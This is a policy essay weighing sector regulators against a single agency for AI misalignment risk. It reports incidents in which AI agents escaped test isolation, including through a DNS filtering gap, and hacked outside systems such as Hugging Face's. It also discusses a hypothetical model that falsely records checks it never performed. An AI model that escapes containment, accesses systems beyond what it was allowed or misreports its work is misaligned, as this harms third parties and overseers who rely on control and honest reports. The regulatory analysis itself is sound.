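# Who should be responsible for AI misalignment: one accountable institution or many sector regulators

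## What misalignment is and what it means to own the risk

AI misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, with no human misusing it. People have worried about this since the early decades of computing. It became a practical matter for governments once companies began to run models as agents, which plan, write code and operate other computer systems with little supervision.

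A government that wants to manage the risk of misalignment can create one institution with a duty to act, legal powers and a budget. It can also leave the problem to existing regulators in banking, medicine, transport and consumer protection, and perhaps ask an office close to the head of government to coordinate them. The choice depends partly on what sort of failure misalignment is, because existing agencies handle some technological failures well and have little experience of others.

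### A breakout during a test

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack began when a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software to run code. The agent then gained wider permissions and moved through the internal network. It took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not initially know which model the agent was using. About a week later, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the agent had used a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

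OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their safeguards deliberately lowered. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper, reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI classifies the episode as "misaligned model activity".

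The example fits that label imperfectly. The engineers wanted to see attacks and had removed some of the safeguards, so hacking was part of the plan. But nobody intended the models to cross the boundary around the test or to attack that victim. Still, no outsider was misusing the models, and thousands of effective steps against a real network are hard to describe as a breakdown.

### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

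*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts AI risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system causes harm knowing that the developer did not intend it. In a mistake, no actor has bad intent. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The paper treats structural risks separately. These arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, and no change to a single system would have prevented them.

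This definition depends on the word "knowing," which Shah and colleagues read very broadly. It covers both a model with an instinctive bias and a model that training has led to "honestly believe" some harmful act is good. Even on this broad reading, an official investigating a breach could rarely establish what a model knew. A definition based on what the developers and users intended is easier to apply, though it makes misalignment harder to distinguish from malfunction. Competence is a workable way to separate the two. A malfunctioning system fails at its task because a part breaks or information is missing, while a misaligned one succeeds at something people did not want.

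The distinction matters to governments because the remedies also differ. Against misuse, a developer can vet users, train models to refuse harmful requests and guard the model against theft. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, deals with most mistakes. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better supervision during training and, in case that fails, treating the model as an untrusted insider and monitoring its access and actions.

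*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) called for regulators to contain both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that these goals are in tension, because many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that follows instructions will also follow a criminal's instructions. They think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until such methods exist, an agency responsible only for misalignment would have a reason to favour obedient models and leave the resulting misuse to others.

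### Loss of control

Misalignment can lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Loss of control can also have other causes. Scherer's 2016 law review article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists corrupted files, security breaches and the speed of computers alongside flawed programming. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, add that malfunctions could cause loss of control even if researchers solved alignment completely.

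Scherer calls a loss of control local when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, and general when no human can. Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and by how hard they are to halt. Their scale starts with "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Next is "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. The worst is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a deviation on that scale, and at most a brief loss of local control.

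The law has no settled definition of loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among critical safety incidents, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats it as a systemic risk. But Stix and colleagues found that definitions disagree on whether there must be no clear path to regaining control, which several require but the European code does not. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, covering a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. The Hugging Face case would meet the bill's definition but not the stricter ones.

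Sector regulators use "loss of control" to mean different things. In road safety, it can mean a car rotating away from the driver's intended path. In aviation it can mean departure from a flight path, in cybersecurity unauthorised access to personal data, and in the nuclear field either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. If a legislature told every agency to report "loss of control" in AI without defining it, the agencies would report different kinds of events.

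### Why the risk is hard to assign

Misalignment usually originates in training, but the harm appears in use, often at another organisation. Scherer considered how a court might treat a system that keeps learning after its sale, and so behaves partly according to experiences its designers could not predict. The court may treat those experiences as a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees the original maker from liability, and the victim may then have nobody to claim against. Yet designers want some of this unpredictability, because it lets a system find solutions no person would have considered. If a model stops learning before release, the superseding-cause argument is weaker and more of the blame falls on training.

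The same model also serves many sectors. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers release models through general-purpose channels not tied to any industry, after which other firms build them into products, possibly including safety-critical ones. Suppose a model has learned to report checks it never carried out. A medical regulator might see a few odd records and a banking regulator a few bad audits. Neither would have much reason to suspect a common cause, and only the developer could retrain the model.

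A good argument for sector regulators is that how much damage a flaw does depends on where an organisation puts the model, what tools it supplies and what it authorises the model to do. Stix and colleagues recommend that governments focus on those conditions for now, because governments can act on them today, while the science of models' capabilities and tendencies is still unsettled. A banking supervisor knows far more than any AI agency about which permissions are dangerous inside a bank. So part of the risk lies in the sectors, even when its cause lies elsewhere.

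In some cases, more parties share the blame. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked a third party's system over the internet after an independent testing company misconfigured the set-up, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The developer, the tester and the victim were separate organisations, and ordinary human error contributed.

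### Six functions of an owner

"Owning" the risk of misalignment involves six functions, and a debate about who should own it needs to distinguish them. Detecting means noticing that a system is behaving in ways nobody intended. Testing means looking for such behaviour on purpose, preferably before anyone is hurt. Setting rules means deciding what developers and users must do. Ordering correction means compelling a company to retrain, restrict or withdraw a model. Responding to emergencies means using similar powers within hours, following plans made beforehand. The "AI Kill Switch" bill that members of Congress were promoting in August 2026 concerns this function. Answering for failure means explaining what went wrong, bearing some of the consequences and changing course.

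Private companies did much of this work in the Hugging Face case. The victim detected the intrusion. OpenAI had designed the test and run the controls that failed, and it then investigated its own models.

Responsibility is different from accountability. A body is responsible for a task if it has to carry it out, and accountable for a result if it has to answer for it, including the parts that others did. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models and studies their risks but does not regulate. It is responsible for the quality of its tests, but nobody could fairly hold it accountable for a company that read the results and released the model anyway. A body that is accountable but has no powers gets blamed for failures it could not prevent, while an agency that has powers but is not accountable can ignore problems.

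An agency that is the single accountable owner of misalignment risk must have a duty to act on the risk, have the means to act, and answer for failure. The developer remains responsible too. A court can order it to pay damages while a legislature asks the agency why the model was running.

### The three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, sector regulators work alone, each applying its existing powers to AI in its own field. A government can add a body that coordinates the work of other agencies but usually has no enforcement powers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could fill this role in the United States, and the Cabinet Office is the comparable office in Britain, where the government reorganised its AI work in July 2026. The third option is to make a single agency accountable, either a new one or an existing one with new duties. The table shows each arrangement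 in its pure form, but real governments mix them.

| Function | Sector regulators alone | With a coordinating body | Single accountable owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Each watches its own field | The coordinator pools reports | The owner gathers reports from developers and sectors |
| Testing | Each tests products in its field | The coordinator arranges shared tests | The owner tests the underlying models |
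| Setting rules | Each writes its own | The coordinator drafts common guidance; regulators make it binding | The owner writes rules for developers |
| Ordering correction | Each acts against firms it supervises | The coordinator can ask but not order | The owner can order a developer to fix or withdraw a model |
| Emergencies | The lead depends on where harm appears | The coordinator convenes the agencies | The owner leads |
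| Answering for failure | Each answers for its field, nobody for the whole | The coordinator answers for the process | The owner answers for the result |

### History of the proposals, 2016 to 2023

Scherer's article contains an early and unusually detailed design for an institution that would own the risk. A statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe, and its standards could include goal alignment and human control. Applicants would submit their source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. It could not ban any system, but the liability rules would give companies a reason to seek certification. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, whereas the makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified one would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, and the victim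 could recover full damages from any of them.

The scheme also gave the agency something to lose. If a claimant won a case but the companies behind the certified system were insolvent, the agency would pay the claimant from a fund. Whenever a claimant won a negligence suit over a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report like those published after air accidents.

Scherer's proposal would exempt research from strict liability if it followed the agency's rules for closed testing, and suggested that those rules might forbid tests on networked computers. Ten years later, this looks like the most far-sighted detail in the article. Under such a rule, OpenAI's liability for the Hugging Face intrusion would have depended on how it had isolated the test. Certification is the weaker part of the proposal. Scherer designed it for systems intended for commercial sale, so it is poorly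 suited to a developer's internal use of a model before or without public release.

The idea of an agency reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the academic Gary Marcus (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked what to do, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). This went well beyond Scherer's proposal, since a company without a licence could not operate at all. According to the law firm Pillsbury's account of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham also favoured licensing, and Marcus took the Food and Drug Administration as a model, under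 which developers would have to show that a program's benefits outweighed its harms.

That same month the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, set out the institutional choices in a draft memo, *Options for an AI Governance Entity*. A standalone agency would concentrate expertise and help stop problems from slipping between jurisdictions, but it would take time and money and be further from specialists in each sector. An office inside an existing department would cost less but might inherit that department's narrow view. A White House unit would be neutral, but it could not regulate directly and would have little influence over independent agencies. SCSP started from the premise that governments should regulate AI by sector and outcome, and it wanted the new body to identify high-consequence uses. That approach suits a credit-scoring tool better than it suits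 misalignment, because a model can become misaligned before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, a commentary also from 2023, accepted that existing regulators would be responsible for AI's effects in their own fields but argued that their separate decisions could not add up to a national policy. Its main concerns were consumers, competition and the power of large platforms, so it makes a stronger case for a specialised regulator than for an owner of misalignment specifically.

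Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating AI models themselves rather than their uses. They focused on "frontier" models, highly capable general-purpose systems that could have dangerous abilities, such as evading human control through deception. Because such abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released model safe, and copies spread fast, the paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting that let regulators see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce compliance. It suggested using the amount of computing power used in training as an initial way to identify these models. It offered two main options for enforcement: a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations, or licences for deploying frontier models and potentially for developing them. Licensing development would allow oversight of a model before any sector regulator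 had a product to inspect.

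## How existing regulators would catch misalignment in their own sectors

Where no agency licenses frontier models, regulators learn of a misaligned model through its use. Suppose again that a model has learned to report checks it never carried out, this time because its training rewarded answers that looked thorough. A brokerage, a medical device maker and a chatbot company all build products on it. Each product works well most of the time, and nobody at the three companies knows about the false reports.

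### A trading agent

The brokerage uses the model as an agent that prepares and sends customers' orders. The agent is supposed to check first that each trade suits the customer, but sometimes it skips the check, records a pass and sends the order.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA requires firms to supervise their business and keep proper records, and an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest requires them to put retail customers' interests first when recommending investments. These duties apply whether a person or a machine does the work, and FINRA has urged firms to keep meeting them when they use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. DLA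 Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) explains that FINRA also expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use. *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, argues that a firm's obligations change materially once an AI system can take actions as well as produce text.

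Some safeguards would work even if the agent's records were false. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to run automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits. These controls would stop an enormous order but let through an unsuitable one of normal size. The firm might find the fault when a customer complained about losses, or when a supervisor compared the agent's log with the database's access records and saw that the agent had never opened the customer's file. FINRA's examiners could make the same comparison, but only if the firm had kept both sets of records.

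FINRA could then fine, suspend or expel the firm and require it to repair its supervision. It would not have to show that anyone meant to deceive the customer, because poor supervision is itself a violation. This helps with AI agents, because fraud cases usually depend on proving a person's state of mind. The SEC similarly used its market access rule to fine Knight Capital $12 million after faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes in 2012, costing the firm more than $460 million. But the case also shows that enforcement can come too late to prevent losses, and FINRA has no authority over a model's developer unless the developer is a brokerage.

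FINRA has described misalignment more directly than most regulators. In December 2025, it warned that AI agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority" and that their multi-step reasoning may be hard to trace. It also listed a possible cause of misalignment, "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions", which could lead an agent to optimise for something that harms investors or markets. It lists ordinary model errors, such as hallucinations, separately.

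A year later FINRA recommended specific controls, including narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A firm that followed the last recommendation could not have deployed the agent in this example. However, these practices are only suggested, and brokers have a commercial reason to want agents that trade. A quarter of FINRA's roughly 3,184 member firms, or about 800, have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

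The SEC has emphasised the danger of misuse instead. Its examination priorities for fiscal 2027 include firms' defences against cyberattacks powered by "super intelligence", the term that has replaced "artificial intelligence" in the document, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have pressed the SEC on agents that trade for retail customers and on the accountability of AI developers.

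In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that trading models might learn that they profit from periods of market stress and then act to make such periods more likely. This behaviour would amount to misalignment, and a supervisor that checked only for inaccurate predictions could miss it.

### A medical device

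The device maker builds the same model into software that compares a patient's new chest scan with earlier ones. Sometimes the software reports no change even though it never opened the earlier scans.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has more control before sale than FINRA has over a broker's software. For many products of moderate risk, the maker must first show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In tests against scans with known answers, each false "no change" would count as a missed finding. A product that often did this would probably fail, but rare misses could go unnoticed within the error rate that the maker declares and the FDA accepts.

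After the device is sold, the maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, normally within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended". This definition is broad enough to include misalignment, so the FDA would not need a new legal category for the false comparisons.

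Recognising the event is harder. A radiologist might open an old scan, find a tumour that the software should have flagged, and treat it as an ordinary miss. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, but only if somebody suspects that a device contributed. Even good reports would show only how often the software was wrong, not that it had skipped the comparison with earlier scans. To find that out, the maker would have to examine records of which files the software opened.

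If the FDA found a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it could order the maker to stop distributing the device and then to recall it. Makers carry out most recalls voluntarily, often after discussions with the agency. If the company that trained the underlying model is only a supplier, the FDA would hold the device maker responsible for controlling what it buys, and the maker would have to persuade the supplier to retrain the model or use a different model.

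The FDA's main guidance on AI is mostly about model error. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks makers to deal with bias, performance that declines as patients or equipment change, and users who misunderstand the output. These concerns are sensible for software that classifies images but less suited to an agent that can choose which steps to perform and give a false account of them. The draft's advice to monitor devices after sale would help with both.

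The FDA can also supervise software that changes, through a predetermined change control plan. The device maker describes future modifications and how it will test them, and the FDA authorises the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. This suits planned retraining, but it offers less protection if a developer updates a general-purpose model and the new version behaves in ways the device maker did not foresee.

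### A consumer chatbot

The third company sells a general chatbot. A user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the chatbot replies that it has checked a drug database and found no problem, although it has not consulted one.

A chatbot that a company markets to treat a disease can be a medical device, and in November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI products for mental health. This company makes no medical claims, so its main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and can order companies to stop them. FTC settlements often bind a company for 20 years and can require outside assessments. In some privacy cases, the agency has also made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data. If the chatbot company trained the model itself, an FTC order could address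 the source of the fault, which neither FINRA nor the FDA could easily do.

The FTC has no equivalent of the FDA's reporting system for devices. It depends on complaints, lawsuits, journalists and its own inquiries. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). It asked how the companies measure, test and monitor their products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). A study of this kind could reveal a pattern that individual complaints do not, but it can take the FTC years to complete (Claims Journal, 2025).

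States have similar consumer protection laws. In June 2026, several of them subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of its chatbot's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Some states have also passed laws that address particular AI harms. *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) notes that Nevada and Illinois have extended their bans on unlicensed therapy to chatbots. California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California rule is especially useful for misalignment, because the obvious defence in such cases is that nobody told the system to do what it did.

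### The FTC's probe of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described the probe as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. Over the preceding months, companies had disclosed that their agents had gone beyond human instructions, reached the internet and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been concerned about the companies before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but that the attack made the matter more urgent.

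The FTC's probe had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that lets it collect evidence before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency planned to send demands to other organisations, including METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, according to the official who spoke to Reuters.

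On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not identify them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors that day. It had told them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that it expected to keep receiving a disproportionate share of government scrutiny.

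### What the FTC's legal basis can reach

Deception and unfairness are separate legal grounds. A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

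Deception rules are easier to apply to an AI developer, which explains why the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as incident records. If a company told customers that it isolated its tests from the internet, the FTC could check that claim against the company's internal documents. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that voluntary safety statements could become evidence in this way. Its main example is a set of Anthropic tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. An error had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed its records after a competitor's disclosure. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

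The example also shows the limits of deception law. The false statement was in an instruction to a model, which is not a consumer, so the FTC would need a misleading public claim about the tests or their safeguards. A company that publishes detailed safety commitments gives the agency more statements to check, so vigorous enforcement could discourage openness. Laws that require developers to publish their safety practices, such as California's Senate Bill 53, reduce this problem.

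The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company broke no promise, and the words "likely to cause" let it act before an injury, but the practice must pose a risk to consumers. In the Hugging Face case, the immediate victim was a company, and the attack was carried out partly by a model that OpenAI had not released. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, and it might argue that the intrusion endangered the data of Hugging Face's users. That would be harder to prove than a case about a chatbot that misled its paying customers. A case would be harder still if a model behaved dangerously during internal deployment and the company contained it in time.

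Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. This would fit much of the Hugging Face case but fits misalignment in general less well, since an agent doing routine office work might attack another system without any such instruction. Curi reports that Ferguson has also agreed with other officials that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. A rule about release would have done little in the Hugging Face case, because the damage came from testing.

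The FTC's remedies also have gaps. It cannot license training or require the whole industry to test models before use unless it completes a long rulemaking or Congress gives it new powers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way to recover consumers' money in court. It can still impose detailed requirements on a company that settles. Anthropic's warning about changes to model design suggests that investors should take the possibility of such requirements seriously, even though the FTC has no AI-specific statute.

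### The case for relying on sector regulators

The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework* (White House, March 2026) asks Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends that Congress instead support AI applications in each sector through existing regulators with subject expertise and through industry-led standards. The framework does not discuss misalignment directly, but the arrangement it recommends would determine who handled it.

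The idea predates the Trump administration and has support outside it. MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, wanted a new agency for social media, search engines and online marketplaces, but argued that even this agency should regulate AI only as it appears in those industries. The Obama administration had advised against broad regulation of AI research or practice, and the Biden and first Trump administrations also left most AI regulation to existing agencies.

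The main reason to rely on existing regulators is that they know their sectors, and the damage a flaw does depends on where an organisation uses the model. A medical regulator can judge how many missed findings are tolerable for a given disease. An AI agency would have to learn this for every field or get it from the regulators that already know it. In TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes the related argument that governments should regulate outcomes and not the technology.

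Existing regulators also have powers they can use immediately. The FTC sent its demands about three months after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. A new agency would need a statute first, and companies would probably challenge its early decisions in court. Firms already know how FINRA and the FDA work, and a broker would not have to satisfy two agencies with different ideas of adequate supervision.

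Regulators can also influence AI suppliers through the businesses they supervise. MacCarthy cites New York City, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias. The rule applies to employers, but a supplier whose tool fails will lose customers. If FINRA required records that a brokerage could verify independently, developers would have a reason to provide them. This works best when customers can choose among suppliers and can detect the fault.

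MacCarthy also presents the opposing argument, made by the economist Anton Korinek and others. Regulating general-purpose models takes great skill in machine learning and less knowledge of any particular business, so one agency could build that skill and share it with the other regulators. This argument seems stronger for misalignment than for hiring discrimination. An employment regulator knows what discrimination looks like, whatever software is involved, but a broker's examiner or a device reviewer wouldn't normally know how to tell whether a false record came from a software bug or from something the model learned in training.

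Sector regulators can oversee AI products without AI development being left unregulated. Kraus argues that the framework helps to shield development, because it directs federal oversight towards specific applications and asks Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. Some harms would then fall outside every sector. The case for sector regulators does not depend on blocking these state rules. A government could use FINRA and the FDA for the products they understand and still require developers to report what happens during training.

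### Staff and expertise

On the same 2023 panel as Shneiderman, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued that the federal government had 2.1 million civilian employees and 50 independent regulatory bodies, many of them already working on AI. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI is unregulated, but it does not show that the agencies can investigate a misaligned model. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University gave the panel what is probably better advice. TechTarget reported Tiedrich as saying that agencies should review their resources and work out what more they need before a new regulator is created.

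Some of the agencies have since shrunk. In March 2025 the US health department said it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, but that the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors. In May 2025 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told a House committee that the agency planned to go from about 1,200 staff to about 1,100. FTC staff also handle mergers, fraud and privacy, so only a small part of the agency could work on frontier models. The figures don't show how many of the remaining staff understand machine learning, and a few good specialists could matter more than the total number of staff.

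FINRA, by contrast, is funded by its members' fees, but it too is still learning about AI agents. Greg Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer, has warned that agents may be too autonomous and opaque for existing control frameworks, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. Asking firms about their experience is a reasonable way to learn how agents behave in brokerages, but it is unlikely to reveal much about how the agents were trained, which firms rarely see.

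In its framework, the White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, partly by consulting the developers. It makes no similar request for the FDA, the FTC or the other regulators its sector-based approach depends on.

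## Failures that no sector regulator covers

More machine-learning specialists would help the FDA and the FTC with the products they already oversee, but would not widen either agency's mandate. A coverage gap is a harm or activity that falls within no agency's mandate, or that each agency believes is another's. Sector regulation of AI leaves at least four such gaps. First, developers train models and use them internally before any sector is involved. Second, one model can fail in many sectors at once. Third, early signs of a fault can be spread so thinly across agencies that none reacts. Fourth, some harms belong to no sector.

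### Training and internal deployment

Most product regulation begins when a company offers something for sale. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, notes that marketing a drug triggers FDA regulation and that AI has no comparable trigger. Starting regulation earlier is awkward because, as the institute observes, Walmart would be an AI company if building an AI system for internal use were enough to make a company part of the AI market.

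OpenAI's pause of September 2026 shows that failures can happen before a product reaches that gate. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and this failure happened during research. On 20 September, an agent was doing a training task that involved searching the web. It was supposed to have no live internet access, and OpenAI had routed its traffic to a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

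OpenAI's monitoring system detected within 15 minutes that the model had reached the live internet, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Only the first assumption failed. OpenAI still paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, while it fixed the gap and retested the system. It announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

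ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers ran normally while the company paused training of its frontier models, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. A regulator that watched only products would have seen nothing unusual.

OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Staff from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) have since begun evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but none of the four is a public body that could order a halt.

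A defender of self-regulation could reasonably say the system worked. The company caught a minor breach quickly, stopped expensive work and told the public. It also blocked the route at two independent layers and has a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is an improvement, though the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and much of the delay in September may have come before that. But this defence depends on the company continuing to behave this way when a pause would cost it more.

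A model deployed internally can do more damage than one confined to a research sandbox. OpenAI's employees use new models outside the sandbox, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Misalignment can therefore first become visible during internal use, which sector regulators don't observe.

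California has closed part of this gap. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The bill's incident-reporting rules are narrower. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, which the September breach did not. Another provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether a few questions to a chatbot qualify.

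During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". No sector regulator could impose that requirement. The paper presents the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power as a goal, but concedes that AI developers would struggle to match their rigour.

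### One model failing in many sectors at once

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts of a system break for the same reason. Suppose a hospital uses one AI product to read scans and another to audit the readings. If each misses 1 error in 100 independently, both will miss the same error about once in 10,000. If both products run on the same model and therefore tend to miss the same errors, the rate could be close to 1 in 100. A regulator that reviewed each product separately might approve both without learning that the second catches almost none of the errors the first misses.

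The same problem exists between sectors, where the response is harder to organise. If banking, medical and transport regulators all learned in the same week that a widely used model falsifies records, each would have to decide whether firms should stop using it. A hospital might have no substitute, while a bank could go back to its old software within a day. The faulty model would stay in use if every regulator waited for another to act first, but a rival model might not have enough capacity if every sector switched to it at once. Each regulator could make a defensible decision for its own sector without anyone considering the combined effect.

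Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares general-purpose models with electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the appliances that use it. Researchers and regulators can usually buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but they cannot reproduce the training of the largest models. Most of what they know about that training comes from what companies volunteer.

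Hadfield proposes a national registry. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would confidentially tell the government the model's size, what data it was trained on, what tests the developer had run and what risks the developer knew of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new recruit may legally work. If the government suspended a registration, the model would lose its customers in every sector at once. The registry is a good answer to a common-cause failure, but it would have done nothing about OpenAI's September breach, because nobody was yet trying to deploy that model.

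Even when regulators find a common fault, they may struggle to say whose it is. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about governments in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) apply the idea to the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties among the company that provides a model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system. They argue that this division relies on each party disclosing enough to the next, and that agents widen the differences in what each party knows.

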